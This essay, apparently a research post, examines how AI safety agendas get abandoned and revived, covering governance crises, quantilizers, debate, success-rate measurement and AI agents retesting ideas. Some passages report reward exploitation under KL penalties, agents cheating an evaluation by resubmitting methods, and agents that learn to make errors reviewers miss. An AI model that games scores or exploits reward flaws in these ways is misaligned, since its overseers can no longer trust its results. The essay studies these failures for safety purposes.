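An agenda might gain 3 units of progress with probability 0.4 and lose 1 unit with probability 0.6 in each trial. The average gain is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 units per trial, so the agenda is worth pursuing. If groups quit once their own average result is negative, 60% will quit after one trial, all believing that a worthwhile agenda is bad.

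The other 40% would quit only after four bad results in a row. In the long run, 31% of the original groups never quit, and these groups learn the true value of +0.6. The average belief across all the groups, including those that quit, settles at about −0.43.

If an agenda is bad, with only a 0.2 chance of gaining 3 units, each trial loses 0.2 units on average. One group in five starts with a success and overrates the agenda, but these groups keep trying, and all of them eventually quit. The rule therefore corrects all of the mistaken optimism about the bad agenda but hardly any of the mistaken pessimism about the good one.

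Fields seldom drop an idea completely. More often, they give it less money and fewer people. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this is enough to produce the bias. In his example, the true average is zero and results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59% of them are below zero. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67.

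Better reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell proved that ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are right on average. But more than half of them still underestimate what they're sampling if they take more samples when their first impression is good, and both the results and their prior beliefs follow bell curves.

Ideas that need time to mature do even worse. Denrell and colleagues describe a simulation by Denrell and March in which firms with the better long-run technology tended to fail before it paid off. An alignment idea that needs more capable models than exist today is in a similar position.

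Some evidence of the effect comes from outside simulations. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less.

### More trials, or other people's trials

A group can protect itself by committing to several trials before it first decides whether to quit. The table applies this to the good agenda. After the first decision, groups return to the earlier rule and quit as soon as their average is negative.

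| Trials before the first decision | Quit at that point | Quit sooner or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 34% | 43% |
| 10 | 17% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 13% |

Ten groups that run one trial each and publish the results get nearly the same protection for a tenth of the cost, with only a 17% chance that their pooled average is negative. But because all ten rely on the same record, they all quit together if it is negative, and nobody is left to discover the mistake. If each group looked only at its own result, the chance of all ten quitting after one trial would be 0.6%. A field probably does best if groups share their results but a few continue even when the pooled average is negative.

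Sharing also has to include both good and bad results. A newcomer who has heard only of one famous failure is in the same position as the 60% who quit, even though the newcomer hasn't run a trial.

An experiment on trust suggests that people judge others more accurately when they also see the results of the choices they didn't make. Participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They generally underestimated how trustworthy the people were. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants became less cynical when they also learned how the people they had turned down would have behaved, but not when they learned only about the people they had trusted.

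But people can be slow to return to an option even when they can see it has improved. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants made repeated choices while one option gradually got better or worse. When the option was improving and participants saw only the results of the options they chose, they made the better choice 44% of the time. Seeing all the results raised this only to 52%, compared with 64% when the option was getting worse. So publishing newer results from a dropped agenda would help, but it might not bring many people back.

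Sometimes an outside event makes people try again. When a strike closed part of the London Underground in 2014, commuters had to find other routes. About one in twenty kept the new route afterwards, so some commuters had evidently been using a worse one for years.

Denrell and March point out that persistence has a drawback, because the same measures also keep people working on ideas that really are bad. In the example of the bad agenda, a group that quits as soon as its average is negative loses exactly 1 unit in total. A group that commits to ten trials loses 2 units on average before it first decides whether to quit.

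### Famous failures are a selected sample too

Some questions cannot be put to ten trials. Very few boards, for instance, have tried to remove the head of a frontier company. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways in which organizations learn from such rare events. They can study the event in detail and consider several interpretations of it, or they can simulate experience by working out what nearly happened and what might have happened under other conditions.

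March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on a lesson and getting it right. A dramatic event can quickly produce agreement. According to *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer*, an event seems critical because of its place in history, its place in the development of people's beliefs, and its power as a metaphor. But an event can have all three features without being typical.

As a result, successes can be undercounted. If boards tried to hold their companies back in twenty disputes and won fifteen, most of the wins would go unnoticed, because a chief executive who gives way just releases a product later. An outsider who heard about all five defeats and one of the wins would think that boards lose 83% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI companies. Boards may lose most disputes, but a list of public defeats can't show whether they do.

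### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the company. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, who had no votes on the board.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to the employees' revolt and investor pressure, and notes that people still dispute exactly what happened.

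The case shows that a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to keep the company together afterwards. This probably applies to any AI company whose value depends on staff who could easily find work elsewhere. Many people concluded more broadly that a company's own governance can't restrain it.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is limited evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous project. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the board never tested its power to halt a model.

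The lesson narrows further if we ask what might have happened, as March and colleagues recommend. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation. Employees were also about to sell some of their OpenAI shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and a rival employer was ready to hire all of them. A board that explained a specific danger to its staff, at a time when they had less to lose, might have kept more of their support. It might still have lost, and we can't tell from one case whether it would have.

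Someone with no idea how often boards win such confrontations might treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and so expect a board to win half the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing one board lose should lower that estimate to one in three. This is a large change for one event, but far too small to justify concluding that governance cannot restrain a company.

Later events at OpenAI also complicate the lesson. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would stay in control. The legal structure had failed to keep Altman out, but it restrained the company once public officials could enforce it. This fits the view of Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, that self-regulation fails without outside oversight.

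### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the OpenAI crisis. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by people who helped design it, came out three weeks before Altman's dismissal and called the trust a "modest experiment". A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, though the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details.

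Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a more elaborate structure. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. The trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

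Public shareholders therefore have little say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's power does not expire. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes.

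This protects Anthropic's board from a shareholder revolt, but OpenAI's board had that protection too. Its investors had no votes, and Altman still came back. The reaction of Anthropic's employees matters more, and the new structure gives them a formal role. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, its control over one of those four is limited. If the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore count on only three seats in a serious dispute.

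Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its members in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The employees might well side with the trust, and a vote is more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, but they are the same kind of people who used such a threat to reverse the board's decision at OpenAI.

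A structure can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangements just before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement was still not public.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. No dispute between the trust and the founders seems to have become public, so the governance structure has neither succeeded nor failed yet. What happened at OpenAI was one defeat under different rules, which is not enough reason to dismiss this structure or company governance in general. The filing's detailed description of the structure is even weaker evidence that it will work.

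### Quantilizers and a penalty that resembles them

If the hot stove effect is common in AI safety research, some abandoned agendas should prove useful when researchers return to them. Quantilizers seem to be an example, though a less clear one than they first appear.

A system that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions that a trusted person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was originally. If *q* is 10% and a trusted person would do something catastrophic one time in a million, the quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000.

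With the similar penalty that companies often use in reinforcement learning, a language model's training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. The old model is usually the pretrained model or a lightly trained version of it. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by *e* to the power of (reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, the trained model starts from familiar behavior and favors the parts of it with higher reward.

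But the penalty limits only the average change, whereas a quantilizer limits the change for each action. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward and scores 20β more than the others. The penalty allows training to multiply that answer's weight by about 485 million, and the model ends up giving it 99.8% of the time. The protection also weakens if a company trains in several stages and measures each penalty from the previous stage's model. Even if a quantilizer limited each stage to a tenfold increase, three stages would allow a thousandfold increase.

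Myopia, another old safety idea, may have returned in a similar way. It means limiting how far ahead a system's rewards extend, so that the system gains nothing from long-term schemes. Companies have often ended a training episode when the model finishes its reply, mainly because this makes it easier to tell which output earned the reward. They could drop this practice if it became inconvenient, and some may already train models over longer conversations.

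Neither case is a good example of the hot stove effect, because no bad result seems to have driven people away from these ideas. Both cases show that parts of an old idea can be practical. But we can't tell from the method's popularity whether it prevents catastrophes, which was the original reason for proposing it.

### Debate from 2018 to 2026

Debate, a method for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, had a real setback. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. If one system argues that a long computer program is safe, the other can point to the flawed line, and the judge needs to check only that line.

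The theory was promising. Irving and his coauthors showed that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle a much larger class of problems (PSPACE) than it could by checking a single argument (NP). In their first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing a few pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%.

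In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious difficulty they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been running debates between people on hard questions, many of them about physics. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it that neither side could find. If the argument has 100 steps and the honest debater has no idea which is wrong, a guess will be right 1% of the time. A judge who accepts any argument that nobody can fault will fall for this trick, but rejecting such arguments means also rejecting long arguments that are correct.

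Barnes later founded METR, and Christiano turned to other research. Others continued, and in 2024 the approach had some experimental success with language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more mixed results. Debate beat having a single AI argue for its answer. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

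In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published new debate rules to address the problem from 2020. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to find the mistake. The first system then has to say where those probabilities are wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the mistake is either. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The proof is about ideal players and doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest ones.

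A separate paper that year from Britain's AI Security Institute, with Irving among its authors, listed further conditions for relying on debate, including that training make the system good at the game and that the system stay honest after release. Irving now heads Resolution, the new organization that Coefficient Giving is funding, so at least one of debate's inventors has the means to continue. Debate still seems to be an active research programme and not yet a dependable safety method, and some researchers say that all methods of this kind are hard to get working.

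Debate survived its bad result partly because Barnes and Christiano described the difficulty so precisely that, five years later, other researchers could work on that specific problem.

### What a comeback proves, and when to quit anyway

A comeback shows that somebody thought an idea was worth another try. Conditions may also have changed, since the 2024 experiments needed language models that didn't exist in 2018. The people who left may have been right to leave, because the idea may not have been workable with the tools they had. A comeback also doesn't show that the idea is right. Wentworth, who used debate as his example of an easy problem, would say that debate lasts because it keeps producing modest results.

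Ideas that return are also a biased sample, because people notice when someone revives an abandoned idea but hear nothing more about the ones that deserved to be dropped. The example of debate can't show that the field gives up too easily unless we know how many abandoned ideas would fail again.

Quitting after a single bad result can be correct if there is little time left. Suppose a group thought its agenda was equally likely to be the good one from the earlier example (+0.6 per trial) or the bad one (−0.2). One failure lowers the probability of the good one to 43%, and the expected value of another trial to +0.14. The group could switch to safer work that yields a certain +0.2 per trial. If it has time for three more trials or fewer, it should switch now. If it has time for four or more, it should try the agenda once more, because a success would give it information it could use in all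 the remaining trials.

If each trial takes two years, a group that expects human-level AI in six years should quit, and one that expects it in eight should continue, even though they agree about everything else. MIRI gave up its private programme in 2020 partly because of this kind of reasoning. A group that quits because of its deadline should record that as the reason, since people with more time or faster methods might reasonably try again.

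## How to measure success rates when failures are missing

Measuring how often an approach succeeds requires counting the attempts that failed as well as the ones people remember. Medical researchers do this with cohort studies, in which they choose a group of people at the start and follow all of them, whatever happens to them. The study of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul worked the same way, and someone could do a similar study for AI safety.

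### Following every attempt from the start

The researcher first chooses a period, such as 2018 and 2019, and lists every attempt that began then. The list has to come from records made at the time, because people asked today will leave out projects they have forgotten. Before tracing what happened to these attempts, the researcher writes down what will count as success and when to check for it. A group might succeed if it is still working on its original problem after five years, or if people outside it have built on its results. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that makes a favorite approach look good. The researcher then traces every attempt, putting as much effort into the obscure ones as the famous ones.

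No single AI safety source would supply the whole list, but several would supply parts of it.

| Source | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grant records, such as those of the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving | Names, dates and amounts from before anyone knew the result | Attempts that no funder supported |
| Intakes of incubators and training programmes | New groups and projects at their very beginning | Rejected applicants, and intakes that nobody published |
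| Saved copies of old directories | Groups whose websites have gone | Groups that opened and closed between two copies |
| The annual index of research agendas | Agendas with as few as one worker | Anything that ended before 2023 |
| US nonprofits' tax returns | Yearly signs of activity | University institutes and teams inside companies |

Old directories could miss many groups. If 30% of groups close each year and someone saves a copy of the directory every two years, more than a quarter of new groups will never appear in any copy. Company teams are probably the hardest to list. Outsiders know when OpenAI's Superalignment team began and ended because OpenAI announced it, but a company can start and drop a small team without telling anyone.

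Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many attempts are missing from both. Suppose grant records list 60 groups and an old directory lists 50, with 30 groups on both. The directory contains half the groups in the grant records. If it also contains half of all groups, there were about 100, and 20 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because groups with grants are more likely to get into a directory, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

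A researcher also has to compare attempts at the same age, especially in a fast-growing field. Suppose 15% of groups close every year. If 10 groups started ten years ago and 90 started last year, about 78 of the 100 are still open, even though only one group in five lasts ten years. The follow-up of the 48 agendas from 2023 avoids this problem by checking them all after two years, but it starts with agendas that were already live rather than new ones.

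Even a complete cohort can mislead if some groups take on harder problems than others. In their review *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) describe a study of British fertility clinics. Private clinics could choose patients with a good prognosis and so had fewer failures. Public clinics weren't allowed to screen patients and did worse at first, but they improved faster. Ranking the clinics by their early success rates would have given the private ones credit for having easier cases. To account for this in AI safety, a researcher would have to record how hard each problem looked at the start, and experts may well disagree about that.

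### What the missing cases could change

Some attempts will be impossible to trace. The researcher can still work out the lowest and highest success rates that are consistent with what is known. The lowest assumes that every missing attempt failed, and the highest that every one succeeded:

lowest rate = known successes ÷ all attempts

highest rate = (known successes + missing attempts) ÷ all attempts

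The table applies this to two imaginary practices.

| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts started | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts traced | 8 | 18 |
| Known successes | 6 | 9 |
| Success rate among traced attempts | 75% | 50% |
| Rate if every missing attempt failed | 30% | 45% |
| Rate if every missing attempt succeeded | 90% | 55% |

The data don't show whether A or B has the higher success rate. A's rate is 25 percentage points higher among traced attempts, but its true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and B's anywhere from 45% to 55%. If every missing attempt failed, A's rate is 30% and B's is 45%.

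Whether A did better than B depends on how many of the missing attempts succeeded. If one of B's two missing attempts succeeded, B's success rate is 50%, and A's is higher only if more than a third of its 12 missing attempts succeeded. That could easily be true, since 75% of A's traced attempts succeeded. It could also be false, because attempts are often hard to find because they failed. Still, Sempere's review of grants found unpublished work, which is a reason not to assume that every missing attempt failed.

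The width of each range equals the share of attempts that are missing, so the best way to narrow it is to find more of them, though not necessarily all. Suppose a determined search for six of A's missing attempts, chosen at random, finds one success and five failures. The possible range shrinks to 35–65%, and the best estimate for A is 40%, because about one in six of the attempts still missing probably succeeded too. Searching hard for a few missing attempts chosen at random is better than searching briefly for all of them, because a brief search would mostly turn up the ones that are easy to find.

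These ranges account for missing information but not for luck. A practice with a true success rate of 50% will have eight or fewer successes in 20 attempts about a quarter of the time. The ranges also assume that exactly 20 attempts started. If 30 had started, A's lowest possible rate would fall to 20%.

### Starting from closures instead

A case-control study takes less work than following a whole cohort because it starts from the outcome. The researcher samples groups that closed (the cases) and groups that stayed open (the controls), then checks how many in each sample had used a given practice.

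Suppose 100 safety groups relied on one donor and 100 had several. Within five years, 40 of the first kind closed and 20 of the second. A researcher who doesn't know these totals samples 30 closed groups and 35 open ones. On average, 20 of the closed groups will have had one donor and 10 several, and 15 of the open groups will have had one donor and 20 several. The odds ratio compares the two samples:

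(20 ÷ 10) ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 2.67

This equals the ratio in the full population, where the odds of closing were 40 to 60 with one donor and 20 to 80 with several. The researcher found it by studying 65 groups instead of all 200.

The method requires both samples to come from the same population, so closed advocacy groups should not be compared with open university institutes. The researcher also needs evidence of each group's practices from before its outcome was known, because former staff may remember a practice differently once they know the outcome. Finally, a group's chance of being sampled must not depend on the practice being studied. If closed groups with one donor were half as easy to find as other closed groups, the odds ratio would fall to 1.33 and most of the difference would disappear.

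A case-control study can't by itself give a success rate, either. In the example, 20 of the 35 sampled groups with one donor (57%) had closed, while the true closure rate was 40%. The sample's figure depends on how many closed groups the researcher chose to include. The method suits questions about which traits are associated with closure, such as whether groups that grow quickly are more likely to shut down. A question such as "how often do new agendas produce anything useful?" requires a cohort.

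### Whether organizations learn from failure

Three well-known studies suggest that organizations learn from failures, including those of other organizations. Better records would be of little use if nobody learned from them.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used a logistic regression to estimate how past successes and failures changed the chance that the next launch would fail, allowing for lessons to fade over time. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they thought it might occur in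 other industries, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American banks were more likely to survive after other banks or savings institutions (thrifts) had failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it more than distant ones. Near-failures of other banks, identified from the banks' ratings, helped more than actual failures, but there was no such difference among thrifts. Dahlin and colleagues explain the result for banks by saying that a failed bank disappears and is forgotten, while one that recovers can tell others how it got into trouble and how it got out. The same explanation applies to safety groups, so a researcher could learn a good deal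 by asking surviving groups when they had come close to shutting down.

*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analyzed the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aspired to, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) examined the same industry and years and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that much of this learning came through the recommendations and rules of outside agencies.

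The statistics behind some of this research are open to doubt. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the usual method, which predicts the next result from the running totals of past successes and failures. They applied it to random data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. Although the data contained no learning, the method found statistically significant learning from failure in most simulations.

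Part of the reason is that between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of successes rises, and the stretch always ends with a failure. Failures therefore seem to follow from a high number of successes. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression offsets this by estimating that each past failure made later ones less likely.

Bennett and Snyder then looked at US liver transplants. The usual method seemed to show that transplant centres learned from patients' deaths, but it found about twice as much "learning" in random data. A better method, which used only the most recent results, found no clear evidence of learning. Bennett and Snyder list the launch and railroad studies among those with a similar design, but they didn't rerun them, and they say that the details of each may have reduced the problem. The journal Strategy Science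 (2026) gave their article its best paper award and commented that qualitative studies, which mostly find that organizations rarely learn from failure, are more informative here than the large samples. The 89% figure for rocket launches is therefore much less certain than it looks.

Even if the three studies are right, learning is harder in AI safety. A rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, and the next launch soon provides another test. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Innovative experiments fail often and for obscure reasons. It is uncertain whether organizations learn from them, and their failures might even make later success less likely. Most new research agendas are experiments of this kind.

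Dahlin and colleagues also stress that a bad process can lead to a good outcome, and vice versa. The more often this happens, the harder it is to learn from results. They think this helps explain why transport has become much safer while hospitals, where very sick patients may die despite perfect care, have made little progress. But aviation shows that people can learn even when mistakes rarely lead to disaster. One analysis found a cockpit error at least every four minutes of flight, but very few accidents resulted. Safety agencies study the errors themselves rather than waiting for crashes.

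AI safety researchers can do the same where they can count outcomes, such as agents that escape from a test or monitors that miss a dangerous action. Lessons about running an organization may also transfer, since hiring too fast can cause a group to close whether it works on AI or on housing. The studies offer almost no help in judging which agenda makes extinction less likely, because no one has ever observed whether an agenda did so.

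### What post-mortems can and cannot do

A post-mortem, a written account of why a project or organization ended, may teach less than readers expect. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and three colleagues, found in 11 experiments with more than 1,800 participants that people overestimate how much failure teaches. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* (2024) gives some of the figures. Participants guessed that 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on the second try, but only 35% do. In another experiment, oncology nurses who had chosen the wrong one of two answers were told so and later retook the test. Other nurses predicted that 86% would now get it right, but only about half did, which is no better than guessing.

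The main problem seems to be attention. People find it unpleasant to think about their own failures, and participants overestimated how many would ask for detailed feedback on their mistakes. Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?* describes five earlier experiments in which over 1,600 people learned less from failure than from success. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, found that the effect was weaker when people received corrective feedback.

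Other people's failures are easier to think about than our own. In *Learning from others' failures*, Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017) gave two groups a management course that taught the same lessons through different stories. One group heard about an entrepreneur who paid for market research, learned that students wouldn't buy expensive coffee, and opened a successful shop in the city centre. The other heard about an entrepreneur who skipped the research, opened near the university and went out of business. People who heard the failure stories thought harder about them and applied more of the lessons in a later task. Readers of a post-mortem may therefore benefit more than the people who wrote it, which is a good reason to publish it.

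The account still has to identify the right cause, and people are quick to blame individuals. Dahlin and colleagues cite a re-examination of industrial accidents in which investigators had first blamed the operator 70–80% of the time, when the true figure was 30–40%. They also describe Israeli fighter crews who watch footage from their aircraft after each mission while they talk through what they thought was happening, and discover how unreliable their impressions were. A safety group can keep dated notes of its plans, forecasts and reasons for a similar check, because someone writing from memory alone will find it hard not to make the outcome look inevitable.

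Groups whose projects succeed should write post-mortems too. Dahlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just succeeded at a task improved most if they reviewed what they had done wrong. If only failed groups write post-mortems, readers will tend to blame the failures on whatever mistakes those groups admit to, without knowing that the survivors made the same ones.

### The price of candour

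Dahlin and colleagues discuss a model in which people report errors honestly only when doing so does a lot of good and little harm to them and their organization. In AI safety the harm can be serious. A researcher who explains why a former employer failed may need a reference from that employer, or a grant from the donor that funded it. The field is small enough that colleagues can often guess who wrote an anonymous account. Donors also have a reason to stay silent, because admitting to a failed grant can make other donors doubt their judgement.

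Funders could make failures easier to report by asking every project for a short closing report, whether or not it succeeded, so that writing one would no longer be an admission of failure. They could also pay an outside body to collect the reports and publish the patterns after a delay, much as transport agencies do for accidents. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are too important to leave to the organizations that had them. However, the railroads had regulators who could force them to cooperate. An outside body in AI safety would depend on goodwill, and probably on money from the funders whose decisions it was studying.

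Withholding details of a failure sometimes protects people outside the field. A full account of why a safeguard failed may help an attacker get past it, and MIRI's worry about speeding up dangerous AI may apply to failed projects too. But measuring success rates takes much less information than repeating the work. A group with dangerous results could publish the date it started, its broad aim, the date it stopped, and whether it stopped because of the results, money or time. It could show the rest to a few trusted outsiders. Secrecy also hides failures that are merely embarrassing, so it would help if someone outside the group judged which details were dangerous.

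### Deciding in advance when to stop

A group's ending is much easier to interpret if, before starting, the group wrote down what results, by what date, would make it give up. Without such a stopping rule, a group attached to its idea can always find a reason to continue, and outsiders can't tell whether a group that stopped had bad results or just got bored.

In the hot stove effect example, the good agenda succeeded in 40% of trials and the bad one in 20%. The table shows what would happen to each agenda under two possible rules.

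| Rule | Good agendas stopped | Bad agendas stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 10 trials with fewer than 3 successes | 17% | 68% |
| Stop after 20 trials with fewer than 6 successes | 13% | 80% |

The longer test is less likely to reject a good idea or pass a bad one, but it requires twice the resources. A group could also choose a stricter or looser rule, depending on whether it is worse to lose a good idea or to spend years on a bad one. Whatever the group chooses, readers can work out how much a failure should count against the idea.

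Stopping rules also prevent a group from repeating tests until one succeeds by luck. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in any one test, it has a 23% chance of looking good at least once in five. A group that reports only the successful test will seem to have found a method that works.

Rules work badly when nobody can say beforehand what progress would look like. This is true of much theoretical work, because a result may be valuable for a reason its author didn't foresee. A group doing such work can still commit to a date for an outside review and to publishing the reviewers' reasons. It should be free to break its rule if circumstances change, provided it says so. For instance, a failed agenda might deserve another year if much better models had just come out.

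### Retesting dropped ideas with AI

Until recently, revisiting an abandoned idea meant persuading a researcher to spend months on it. AI agents may now be able to do some of this work cheaply.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run of five would cost less than $1,000, plus the computing power to train the models.

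The best methods reduced all ten problems, largely without making the models less capable. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

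The experiment also had some safeguards that human research often lacks. Each agent had to finish its paper before seeing the result and couldn't change the paper afterwards. The system recorded all 1,601 methods, including the ones that did badly, so this is one of the few complete cohorts in the field. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score better by chance.

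Left to themselves, such agents probably won't revive many forgotten ideas. They begin by reading published work, so they will inherit its gaps, and on most problems they settled on the approach that dominates the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were of one type. Someone would have to tell them to try a particular old idea. Chen and colleagues showed that this is possible with 30 runs in which the agents were given a human idea to implement faithfully before trying anything else. These runs did about as well as the ones in which the agents chose for themselves.

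What people leave behind when they drop an idea also matters. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine learning papers. The strongest agent overall succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and only 12% of those without code. Another agent succeeded on 15% of the papers without code. Each category contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap, but the results are a strong reason to publish the code of failed projects along with their negative findings.

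A failed retest is therefore weak evidence against an idea that survives only as a description. Suppose a dropped idea has a 30% chance of being sound, and an agent gets sound ideas to work 15% of the time and unsound ones never. One failed retest lowers the chance that the idea is sound only to 27%. If the agent got sound ideas to work 41% of the time, that chance would fall to 20%. Ten retests by the same agent wouldn't help as much as ten by separate teams, because the agent may repeat the same mistake.

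The best ideas to retest are those that have measurable effects on existing models. For example, an agent could repeat the training of Redwood's injury classifier with better choices and count the injuries the classifier misses. Agents could also compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on many more tasks than Google DeepMind tried, or test different ways of penalizing side effects in simulated worlds.

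Other agendas have no score for an agent to improve. Chen and colleagues exclude hard-to-supervise problems from their conclusions, such as how people can oversee an AI system that knows more than they do, or find out what it really believes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is risky to hand these problems to agents. People misjudge such work in systematic ways, so an agent that has learned to please human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. Agents that share the same training may also make the same errors, so ten results that agree could be much weaker evidence than they appear.

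For Agent Foundations, an AI system could check a proof or find a counterexample, because it is clear what counts as a correct answer, but it couldn't settle whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. Some versions of debate can be tested on current models, but success there wouldn't show that they work on a system much more capable than its judge. No agent can rerun the Future of Humanity Institute with a different faculty, or the Center for AI Policy with another five years of funding. Agents can't test MIRI's private programme either, because nobody outside MIRI knows what to test.
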